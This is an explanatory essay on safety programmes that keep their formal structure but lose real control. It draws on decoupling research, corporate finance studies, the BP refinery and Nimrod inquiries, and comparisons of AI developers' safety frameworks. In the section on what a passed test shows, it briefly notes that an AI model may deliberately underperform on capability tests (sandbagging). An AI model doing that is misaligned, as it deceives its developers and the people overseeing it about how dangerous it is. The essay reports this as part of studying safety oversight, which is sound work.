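# Nominal safety programmes: when the formal structure stays and real control moves elsewhere

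## Formal authority and real control in a safety programme

A safety programme is a part of an organisation, with its own staff, rules and reports, that is meant to keep some danger within limits. Railways, hospitals and chemical plants have long had such programmes, and since 2023 a number of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published their own safety rules. A programme's formal structure is the offices, reporting lines and procedures set out in organisation charts and policy documents. This structure can outlast the programme's influence. In a nominal programme, the staff still hold meetings and write reports, but other people make the decisions that the programme exists to govern.

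A nominal safety programme lacks real control, meaning the ability to change, delay or stop a decision against the wishes of those who want it to go ahead. The second half of this definition matters most, because a safety team that agrees with the product managers all year has not shown whether it could stop something they wanted.

### The parts of a programme

Most programmes have six parts. In the mandate, the organisation's leaders name the danger and the activities the programme covers. Staff do the checking, and a budget pays for them. The reporting line determines who hears their findings and, usually, who sets their pay. A right to information lets them see test results, incident records and plans without relying on the goodwill of the team under review. A right to stop lets them halt an activity until somebody has dealt with the danger.

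An outsider can learn a programme's mandate, staff, budget and reporting line from documents. Its rights to get information and to stop work are harder to judge, because a right that looks secure in a policy may fail the first time someone tries to use it.

A safety programme may hold a decision right, which is the recognised authority to settle a given question, or only the right to advise on it. The two differ in practice when the programme stays silent or objects.

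| The programme's right | If it stays silent | If it objects |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | The decision goes ahead | The decision-maker may go ahead anyway |
| To approve | The decision waits | The decision stops |
| To veto | The decision goes ahead | The decision stops |
| To approve or veto, with a superior who can overrule | As above | The decision stops unless the superior sets the objection aside |

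The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a right to advise, because leadership can approve or reject its recommendations under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main set of safety rules. The last row of the table covers a wide range of arrangements, since in most companies somebody can eventually set aside almost any objection. Much then depends on what overruling requires. A chief executive who has to write down the reasons and send them to the board will probably do it less often than one who only has to say so in a meeting. Where saying so is enough, a right to approve gives a safety group little more power than a right to advise.

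In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished the formal right to decide from effective control over the decision, and argued that effective control depends on how information is distributed. They listed overload, urgency and lenient rules among the conditions that affect a subordinate's real authority. Their theory is about superiors and subordinates in general, but it also applies to safety programmes. An overworked chief executive who signs whatever the safety committee recommends has given the committee real control without changing the rules. Conversely, a committee with a veto may know only what the product team put in its slides the evening before, in which case the product team largely decides what the committee will object to.

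### Forty releases

Suppose a software company has a committee that reviews every product release. In one year, the committee reviews 40 releases, accepts 35 and objects to 5. The head of product overrules all 5 objections, and those releases ship unchanged on their planned dates.

Coverage is the share of releases that the committee reviewed, which was 40 out of 40, or 100 percent. Control is the share of its objections that changed, delayed or stopped a release, which was 0 out of 5. The company could truthfully print the coverage figure in its annual report and add that 87.5 percent of releases (35 of 40) went out with the committee's agreement. That sounds healthy, but it measures only how often the two sides wanted the same thing.

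The committee's five failed objections are strong evidence that it was not powerful, but only weak evidence that it had no influence at all. If the cases were independent and the committee had an even chance of prevailing in each, it would lose all five about 3 percent of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If it had a one-in-five chance in each, it would lose all five about 33 percent of the time.

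The count also misses any influence the committee had before the review, when product teams may have fixed problems because they expected objections. Finding that influence would require comparing earlier drafts of the releases with the versions that reached the committee. The count is just as likely to overstate the committee's control. A committee that has been overruled five times may object once the next year and not at all the year after, so the record shows less conflict as the committee loses control. Forty reviews without an objection could mean that the company had nothing dangerous to ship, that its engineers fixed the problems beforehand, or that the committee has given up.

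The head of product may still have judged all five releases better than the committee did, as even a safety programme with real control can make expensive mistakes.

### How control leaves while the programme stays

There are at least six ways to take away a committee's control without abolishing it. The release committee can serve as the example for all of them.

- The decision moves to an earlier or later meeting. If managers sign customer contracts in March, a review in June can alter only details. Or the committee rules in June and a meeting of executives reopens the question in July without it.
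- Approval becomes advice. Someone may change "must approve" to "must consult" in the policy. The wording may also stay put while managers get used to treating a refusal as one opinion among several.
- Managers narrow the scope by definition. The committee reviews every "major release", and the company starts to class most of what it ships as updates. Coverage stays at 100 percent, because the releases that escape review drop out of the total as well.
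- The budget comes from the units under review. A product division that pays for the reviewers can cut two posts after an awkward year, and the reviewers know it.
- Exceptions become routine. A waiver for one urgent release is reasonable. By the tenth there is a form for it, and product teams plan their schedules on the assumption that they will get one.
- The staff end up spread across the units they check. A reviewer who moves into a product team sees more of the work, but now has a manager whose bonus depends on shipping. The committee may have as many names on its list as before.

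Most of these changes can also be made for innocent reasons, so they are hard to interpret from outside. No programme can review everything, and someone has to decide what it covers. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside that framework, through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Whether such a change removes control depends on who can still stop a release because of the risk that was moved.

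Organisations can also involve the programme earlier in a decision. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches outside users. Earlier review helps with the problem of the March contracts, but it does not by itself stop a superior from overruling every objection.

### Two kinds of decoupling

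Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal arrangements and what happens inside it. A cleaning rota can illustrate the two kinds of decoupling.

Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between an organisation's policy and what its members do. For example, a restaurant requires staff to clean the toilet every hour and initial a sheet on the door each time. At closing time somebody initials the whole column, though nobody has cleaned since noon. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between a policy that people carry out and the result they wanted from it. In another restaurant, the cleaner comes every hour but wipes every surface with the same dirty cloth, so the toilet stays dirty.

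Both have counterparts in research on larger organisations. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of studies, describes a radical reform at Swedish Rail. Managers expected near chaos, but rail traffic and the supervisors who ran it carried on almost undisturbed. The review also describes a firm that separated its compliance programme from its actual sales practices. The programme made the firm look respectable while unsound selling spread, until there was too much of it to hide. As an example of means–ends decoupling, the review gives a university that fully implements a system to monitor the quality of its teaching and research, while knowing that the system measures quality poorly.

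Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the gap between means and ends has become the more common and more consequential of the two. They expect it to make internal structures ever more complicated, cause constant reform, and divert resources from the organisation's core goals. Their argument rests on a review and critique of existing research, so "more common" is better read as an informed judgement than as a measured frequency.

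The two gaps need different remedies. The first restaurant has a sound rule that nobody follows, and the owner can fix that with surprise visits or a log that staff cannot fill in afterwards. In the second restaurant, such checks would only confirm that the cleaner came. Someone has to test the surfaces, find that the cloth is the problem, and change the method. Stricter enforcement can even do harm here. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report an argument by Wijen that where cause and effect are hard to see, the rigid rules that secure compliance also remove the flexibility people need to get the result. But in the first restaurant, giving staff more discretion would let them skip more of the cleaning.

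Neither term should be taken as an accusation. Meyer and Rowan, the sociologists who introduced decoupling in 1977, had a deliberate disconnection in mind, but later work found that it isn't always deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them, and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where the response arose locally, without coordination across the firm, decoupling could be intentional or emerge without intent.

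A programme can be nominal without a gap between policy and practice. If the release committee's charter requires its approval for every release, the company broke its own policy five times. If the charter requires only its advice, the company followed the policy and the committee still had no control. Even if the committee had won all five disputes, it could still have been testing for the wrong danger.

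### Safety frameworks at AI developers

An AI developer's safety framework is its published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. A framework usually starts from threats, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it must add safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Careful testers remove the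 model's trained refusals and give it good tools, because a weaker test could wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold. The developer also decides when to test. METR reports that Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every quarter, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold. The safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and limits on use, such as filters and monitoring. Finally, a named person or body decides whether the test results and safeguards justify release. At Cohere this is the chief scientist, and at Naver it is the board or its risk committee.

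METR found safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a provision for updates in all twelve frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had provisions for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. These are counts of passages in documents, so they describe formal structure. Under "accountability", METR counts both xAI's framework, which designates "risk owners", and NVIDIA's, which gives risk teams authority to intervene in product launches. The comparison is also partly out of date. Its latest edition, still current in November 2026, dates from 9 December 2025 and covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's index of the documents, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1. OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since the summer, according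 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European Union's code of practice and the Californian law that requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The two OpenAI documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader who wants to know what binds the company has to consult both.

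## The view that safety programmes are adopted for legitimacy

An organisation may set up a safety programme mainly because outsiders expect one. Investors, insurers, courts and governments can rarely watch how a company handles a danger from day to day, but they can check whether it has a safety department, a written policy and somebody in charge. These give the company legitimacy, in the sociologists' sense that outsiders accept it as a proper organisation and keep supporting it. On this view, the company gets most of the benefit when it announces the programme, and giving the programme real control would cost much more while adding little legitimacy.

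The view also explains why a nominal programme can survive budget cuts. A safety department that never changes a decision can still be worth its cost if having it keeps insurance premiums low and regulators satisfied.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the view its classic form in *Institutionalized Organizations*, which deals with formal structure in general. The usual explanation for formal structure, which goes back to Max Weber, was that large organisations need offices, rules and reporting lines to coordinate complicated work, and that well-structured organisations outcompete the rest. But researchers who studied organisations at work kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and subverted inspections. If formal structure often fails to govern the work, it can't exist only because it is useful for that purpose.

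Meyer and Rowan argued that modern societies develop fixed ideas of what a proper organisation contains. They called these ideas "myths", meaning rules that treat a social purpose as a technical matter and specify the right means to achieve it. People take these rules for granted without checking whether the means work, though calling them myths did not imply that they were false. Professions, laws, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence all spread such rules. Once universities train personnel specialists, for example, a large firm without a personnel department starts to look badly run.

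Safety was one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. As society came to take workplace and environmental hazards seriously, organisations needed safety rules, departments and programmes. A building owner needs No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, to avoid a charge of negligence and, in the extreme case, closure by the state. Meyer and Rowan also observed that a company can commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, and its managers can cite them after a failure as proof that they acted prudently. A safety review could serve the same purpose after an accident.

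Organisations that adopt approved structures gain support and resources, and are more likely to survive, even if the structures do not make them more efficient. How much this matters depends on how easily outsiders can judge the product. Customers can inspect a car and refuse to buy it, but a school's product is much harder to assess, so a school depends more on having certified teachers and recognised courses. Safety programmes are probably more like schools in this respect, because it is hard to tell how many accidents they have prevented.

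The approved structures then get in the way of the work, because they follow general rules and the work consists of particular cases. Meyer and Rowan mention a compulsory curriculum that doesn't suit the pupils in a class, and federal safety inspectors who hold up a firm's dealings with others. Outsiders may also want incompatible things. For example, a software company's investors may expect a release in May while its customers expect a safety review that will last until July.

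The company could deal with this openly in several ways, but each has a drawback. If it refuses to hold the review, it loses legitimacy. If it shuts out the investors and follows the rule exactly, people will soon notice that it can't deliver. If it admits that the review is for show, it destroys the review's value. If it promises a better system next year, it concedes that the present one is inadequate.

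Decoupling lets the company avoid the choice by keeping the review and letting the release go ahead more or less separately. Meyer and Rowan described how organisations do this. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not watch them closely. They define goals by activity, so a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than cure them, and they avoid collecting data on results. Staff settle practical conflicts informally, because applying all the formal rules at once would produce contradictions. A release committee that counts its completed reviews but never follows up its objections would fit this description well.

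Inspection threatens the arrangement because an inspector might compare the structure with the work. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations to keep inspections rare or turn them into ceremonies. They thought outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, since this gives them a more stable relationship with the organisation than close checking would.

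Meyer and Rowan argued that a "logic of confidence and good faith" holds these loosely connected organisations together. People assume that their colleagues are competent and are doing what their job titles suggest. They avoid looking too closely, keep quiet about what they do see and overlook oddities. Meyer and Rowan maintained that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things go well. The article takes no position on whether loosely connected organisations serve society better or worse than tightly controlled ones.

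The article offers six propositions and ideas for testing them, but doesn't test them. It predicts, among other things, that organisations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but quite different practices. The AI safety frameworks that METR compared are similar, which fits the first part of this prediction, but the similarity could have several causes. Boxenbaum and Jonsson list the three kinds of pressure that DiMaggio and Powell proposed in 1983: coercion by governments or powerful partners, imitation of successful peers when nobody is sure what to do, and the shared norms of a profession. Developers may also have copied an arrangement because it worked. To test the second part of the prediction, researchers would have to see what the companies do in practice.

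### Incentive plans and share buy-backs

To measure decoupling, a researcher needs records of what an organisation promised and what it did, and corporate finance has both. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. A long-term incentive plan is supposed to make a chief executive's pay depend on how well the shareholders do. Many of the firms adopted such a plan and then used it little or not at all. In a later article, the two researchers reported that 54 percent of the plans never led to a grant of stock.

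Chief executives had a reason to prefer an unused plan, because a working one would have put more of their pay at risk. Westphal and Zajac found that the gap between adoption and use was especially common in firms with powerful chief executives and in firms that had been performing poorly. They also found that early adopters were more likely to use the plans to align executives' interests with shareholders'. Later adopters may have wanted the legitimacy the plans had acquired by then.

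This suggests that policies become emptier as they become fashionable, but the date of adoption is a weak guide to motive. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a 2009 study by Kennedy and Fiss in which both early and late adopters expected to gain efficiency and legitimacy. The 54 percent figure also means that companies did grant stock under the other 46 percent of plans, at a time when investors were pressing firms to show control over their executives. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss every plan as window dressing.

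Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied share buy-backs, in which a company uses its cash to purchase its own shares from investors. The board approves a written programme that states how many shares the company will buy but not when, so a company can announce a large programme and buy few shares or none. Such programmes spread quickly in the late 1980s. The 412 firms in the sample adopted 544 between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

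Westphal and Zajac found that, on average, a firm bought 9 percent each year of the shares it could still have bought under its programme. They followed each programme for five years and corrected statistically for possible differences between firms with and without programmes.

Their index of the chief executive's power over the board combined four measures:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the average director
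- the proportion of directors who had joined the board after the chief executive took office
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned

Firms with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buy-back programmes. Westphal and Zajac explain that a buy-back uses money the chief executive could otherwise spend on acquisitions, growth or perks. A board full of the chief executive's appointees is less likely than an independent board to insist that the company buys the shares. The announcement may also have already eased investors' demands for bigger changes, such as new management.

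They call these political factors strong predictors, but the effect of power alone was small. A rise of one point in the index, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with purchases about 0.4 percentage points lower per year, against the average of 9 percent. Experience with other programmes seems to have mattered more. A firm bought less if it shared directors with firms that had left their own programmes unfinished. Firms linked only to firms that had bought nothing were estimated to buy about 2 percentage points less a year than firms linked only to firms that had completed their programmes. With a chief executive one point above average on the power index, the difference was about 3.5 points. Firms that had left an incentive plan unused also went on to buy fewer shares. So empty programmes were most likely where a chief executive had both the power to ignore a promise and a chance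 to learn that others had done so safely.

Companies could often safely adopt a plan just for show. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used data from more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that shareholders could react favourably to incentive plans that companies did not carry out. Adopting these plans also made other reforms less likely, including those that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. If the same holds for safety, a nominal programme is harmful as well as useless, because it takes the place of measures that might have worked.

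The reward also depended on what investors believed at the time. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), which summarises further research by Zajac and Westphal, investors reacted negatively to buy-back announcements until the mid-1980s and positively afterwards, as shared beliefs about good corporate practice changed. Meyer and Rowan would predict something close to this, since outside opinion gave the policy much of its value.

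None of these studies has direct evidence of what directors intended when they approved a plan. A firm can have good reasons not to buy back its shares, such as a rise in the price or a sudden need for cash. Westphal and Zajac allowed for cash flow, debt, size and stock returns, so these reasons are less likely to explain the whole pattern. They could not rule out that a board had approved a programme sincerely and then lost the argument with the chief executive a year later. That would produce the same figures through a loss of control after adoption rather than adoption for show.

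A safety programme resembles a buy-back in that it is popular with outsiders but against the interests of somebody powerful inside the company. If Westphal and Zajac's result also applies to safety programmes, they should be weakest where the person who most wants to ship the product also dominates the board. This would be harder to check than it was for buy-backs. An outsider can count the shares a company has bought, but finding out how many safety objections changed a release would require records that only the company has.

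Outside pressure can make empty policies more or less likely. Some studies in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review found more decoupling when organisations were under strong coercion or distrusted whoever was applying it. But in a survey of 302 senior financial executives, those who felt strong pressure from suppliers, customers or shareholders were less likely to keep their company's ethics code separate from its strategic decisions. Companies close to a government that might monitor them were also reluctant to decouple. Plausibly, pressure works better when it comes from people who can find out what the organisation actually did. Public enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether a firm has made a change, since another study in the review found that the firms that had not carried out a change proclaimed it most fervently.

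### Laws that leave compliance undefined

If the law requires a programme, a court can punish a company whose programme is a sham, but it first needs some idea of what a real one looks like. The sociologist Lauren Edelman examined this problem in a 1992 study of American equal employment law. The law prohibited discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with measures that a judge or an official could see, such as an equal opportunity office and a written policy. As these became normal, they came to count as compliance, so employers had helped to decide what the law required of them.

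This can happen without any plan to deceive. An employer who doesn't know what the law demands will probably copy what other employers do. The visible structure can still leave the important decisions with the people who made them before. Westphal and Zajac describe a case study by Edelman and colleagues of a small liberal arts college, whose affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while keeping discretion over hiring and promotion.

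Edelman's results also pose an important challenge to the legitimacy view. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that the structures in her 1992 study eventually changed practice, partly because the people hired to run them tried to do the job even where employers had meant it to be symbolic. Later research on recoupling has followed up that possibility. A company can therefore adopt a programme for appearances and still end up with staff who take it seriously.

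The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec was more pessimistic. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she criticised American rules that reduce a company's liability if it has an effective internal compliance programme. Courts and regulators find it hard to tell an effective programme from a cosmetic one, so a company can reduce its liability with a code of conduct and a training course, even if neither prevents wrongdoing. In her view, the law therefore deters misconduct too little, and companies spend a lot of money on structures that may not work.

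Her argument assumes that the company has a financial motive, while Edelman's does not. Hers is also easier to act on, because legislators could abolish the discount. But without some reward, a company might choose not to search for wrongdoing, because searching produces evidence against it.

The Californian law on safety frameworks raises a similar difficulty because developers write the rules they must then comply with, much as Edelman's employers did. The duty to comply makes it riskier to publish a strict rule for show, since the developer could later have to answer for breaking it, but that risk also gives the developer a reason to write a vague rule instead.

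### Ethics workers in technology companies

Critics have long accused companies that develop AI of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their interest in ethics to protect their reputation. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) investigates what happens inside these companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They included four who worked in machine learning without that focus, to learn how people outside responsible AI saw the staff who worked on it. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

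The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and money, senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind, and product teams often came to the ethics staff only after a model was trained. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Interviewees wanted leaders to require early reviews and to let ethics staff demand changes before release. Without these powers, ethics staff had to persuade people one at a time. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

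Company targets added to the difficulty because managers judged product teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and no comparable number existed for ethics. A doctoral student who had interned at a large platform said his task was to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. His team also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to find out what others had already tried.

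One interview comes close to Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence. A director at a large company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because every product team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches. He added that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his own part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

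Individuals bore the risk when they had no formal support. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company and left when he realised he would have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they took it badly. He said people in such posts were often too junior to make those decisions. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, who often cared most about the work and had more to lose by speaking up. A company with a nominal programme can therefore benefit from its employees' conscience without giving them the authority to stop anything.

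The study can't show how common this is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Most of those who did talk came from the ethics side, and product managers might describe things differently. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. That is suggestive, but the sample is very small. The study mainly covered issues such as fairness, privacy and accountability, so its findings may not apply to teams that test for catastrophic risks.

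Ali and colleagues themselves reject "ethics washing" as too simple an explanation. Ethics staff did sometimes get products changed, though this depended on whom they knew and who happened to care. A small minority of interviewees described firmer arrangements, in which every project began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Most of these interviewees welcomed the arrangements. Such a committee is hard to explain as pure display, even if the company's leaders first became interested in ethics because of bad publicity.

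A company's reason for setting up a programme does not determine what the programme does. A factory owner may install sprinklers only because the insurer insists, and the sprinklers will still put out a fire. A founder who sincerely worries about fires may appoint a safety officer and then ignore everything the officer says. Researchers seldom have direct evidence of motives, and Crilly and colleagues found that decoupling can arise without anyone intending it. If a company did act for appearances, it would probably be generous with the parts of a programme that outsiders can see, such as staff and reports, and reluctant to grant a right to stop work. Researchers can look for this pattern without knowing anyone's motives.

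Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the suspicion from ethics teams to technical safety work. They argue that AI companies can use model evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making a system behave as its developers intend) to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Westphal and Zajac's finding that symbolic incentive plans deterred other reforms makes this plausible. But a test for dangerous capabilities can find a real danger and also help a company argue that no new law is needed. Showing that safety work had displaced regulation would require a case in which legislators or officials dropped or weakened a rule because companies had offered the voluntary measure instead.

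## The view that programmes are carried out but miss the danger

An organisation can keep up a policy for appearances only as long as outsiders don't check what it does. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that this has become harder because governments and the public demand more accountability and management science has spread through society. Organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies say, and in more and more areas, from protecting nature to employee morale. They therefore carry out many policies whose effects nobody can measure well. This narrows the gap between policy and practice but replaces it with a gap between means and ends.

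On this view, the staff of a failing safety programme may be busy and sincere, but they measure things that have little to do with the danger.

Wijen's *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014) is about voluntary sustainability standards. He expects programmes to be carried out but fail to achieve their purpose mostly in fields where it is hard to see what people do, what causes what, and how well their practices work. A restaurant owner can test a surface for bacteria and get the result within days, but a coffee company that requires its growers to follow a forest-protection rule may wait ten years for a result, and even then can't be sure the forest would have disappeared without the rule.

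The same opacity makes the theory hard to test. To count gaps between means and ends, researchers have to measure results as well as activities. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, calls for a shift from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how the programmes affect society and the environment. In safety work, the clearest evidence about results often comes from inquiries after accidents.

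### Checking what is easy to check

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how such gaps arise. Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else in the 1980s and 1990s. An auditor who spends a week in a hospital can find out whether it has a system for reviewing operations and whether the forms are complete, but not whether the surgeons operate well. Power called this "control of control", because the auditor checks the organisation's own checks and sees little of the work itself.

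Organisations then adapt to the audit. In some, a separate office deals with the auditors while everybody else carries on as before, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. In others, people start to organise their work around whatever the auditors count, which is closer to Bromley and Powell's theory because the staff change what they do. Power did not show that audits generally fail, but he complained, among other things, that the people who demanded more audits seldom asked for evidence that they worked.

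### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) reviewed all five of BP's American refineries. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. Under its charter, the panel left the causes of the explosion to other investigators, so its findings concern how BP managed danger in general.

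The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and failed equipment, which can cause fires and explosions. Before the accident, BP mainly used injury rates to measure both. Its fairly effective system for personal safety had improved those rates, but the panel found that BP mistook this improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Other companies used injury rates in the same way.

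A simple calculation shows why the injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of a major explosion. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1 percent annual chance of a major explosion. Its chance of going ten years without one is about 90 percent (0.99 to the tenth power). If neglected maintenance doubles the annual risk to 2 percent, that chance is still about 82 percent. Meanwhile, a campaign for better boots and handrails could halve the minor injuries. Managers would then most likely see fewer injuries and no major explosion over the decade, even though the annual risk of an explosion had doubled.

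BP's audits had a similar weakness. The panel was concerned that they concentrated on whether refineries had the management systems the law required, and it saw no sign that BP used the audits to find out whether those systems were delivering safety. Reporting made the problem worse, because BP combined the figures as they moved up the company, and those that formally reached the head of refining and marketing didn't show how any individual refinery was doing. Headquarters also overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and the panel thought this may have undermined process safety. Bromley and Powell would expect a similar result when an organisation keeps adding programmes without knowing which ones work.

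BP's refineries also did not always comply in time with the company's own standards for equipment inspection, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices, and auditors repeatedly found some of the same faults. Closer compliance would have helped with these failures. BP also collected some figures that bore on process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they meant. Better measures would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The panel recommended indicators covering both the state of the safeguards and past failures, and the CSB also asked BP to use new ones.

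### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whoever writes one has to look for the ways the system could kill people and show that each is under control.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reports that the defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew it up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

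Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. In passages reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he attributed much of this to an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If the people writing the safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, they had little reason to look for evidence against it, and the job became filling in paperwork. The Baker Panel similarly warned that a long stretch without an accident can make people at refineries complacent.

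Haddon-Cave wanted people to think harder about risk, and some of his proposals addressed small habits. In a later speech, he recalled recommending less use of PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch rather than think (Haddon-Cave, 2017). His report also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (UK Military Aviation Authority, 2014), but it rejected the new name.

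The Nimrod is only a partial example of means–ends decoupling, because the method was good enough but people applied it badly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. An inspector who only confirmed that the document existed would have missed the poor work, but one who knew the aircraft and read the argument closely might have noticed it.

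### What a passed test shows about an AI model

An AI developer has to infer how dangerous a model is from indirect measures, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory work, because it can't release the model to find out whether somebody will build a weapon with it. The inference can be wrong even if the developer runs the test exactly as its safety framework requires.

A model may be more capable in use than it was when tested, because it has since been given better tools or further training. It may also deliberately do worse on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an accurate measure of ability doesn't show how much harm would follow, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible real-world effects. A developer may also have set its capability threshold too high, or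 the danger may be one that nobody listed.

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks with older safety practice comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

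In the first version of the study, total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with Anthropic highest and OpenAI second at 33. In the revised version, Anthropic scored 34 percent and Cohere scored lowest at 8, with a median of 18. The table gives the revised results for the four equally weighted parts of the assessment. Its last column shows what a developer would score if it adopted the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks.

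| Part of the assessment | Median | Highest score | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Two of the gaps could let a developer follow its framework and still miss the danger. No framework scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that the developer hadn't already identified. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the developer would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Without such a limit, a developer can put every promised safeguard in place and still be unable to show whether the remaining chance of a catastrophe is one in ten thousand or one in fifty.

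Like METR's counts, these scores are based on documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework could score well even if its threshold were too high to catch anything, and that a company with good internal practices could score badly because it published little. Power's point about auditors applies to the researchers too, since they scored what they could see. They also deliberately chose a demanding standard. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the scores for Anthropic predate version 3 of its policy. The assessment is good evidence that the frameworks leave out practices that older industries regard as normal, but weak evidence about how dangerous any company's models are.

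### Whether stricter compliance would help

California's law on safety frameworks allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Such a fine may get a developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, but it doesn't improve the test. Outside review can have the same limit. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed promised third-party reviews about once a year, but restricted them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could truthfully have reported full compliance without finding out whether the safeguards worked.

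Giving the safety staff more power wouldn't be enough either. Even a BP committee with an absolute veto over refinery operations would probably have approved them if it had seen only injury rates.

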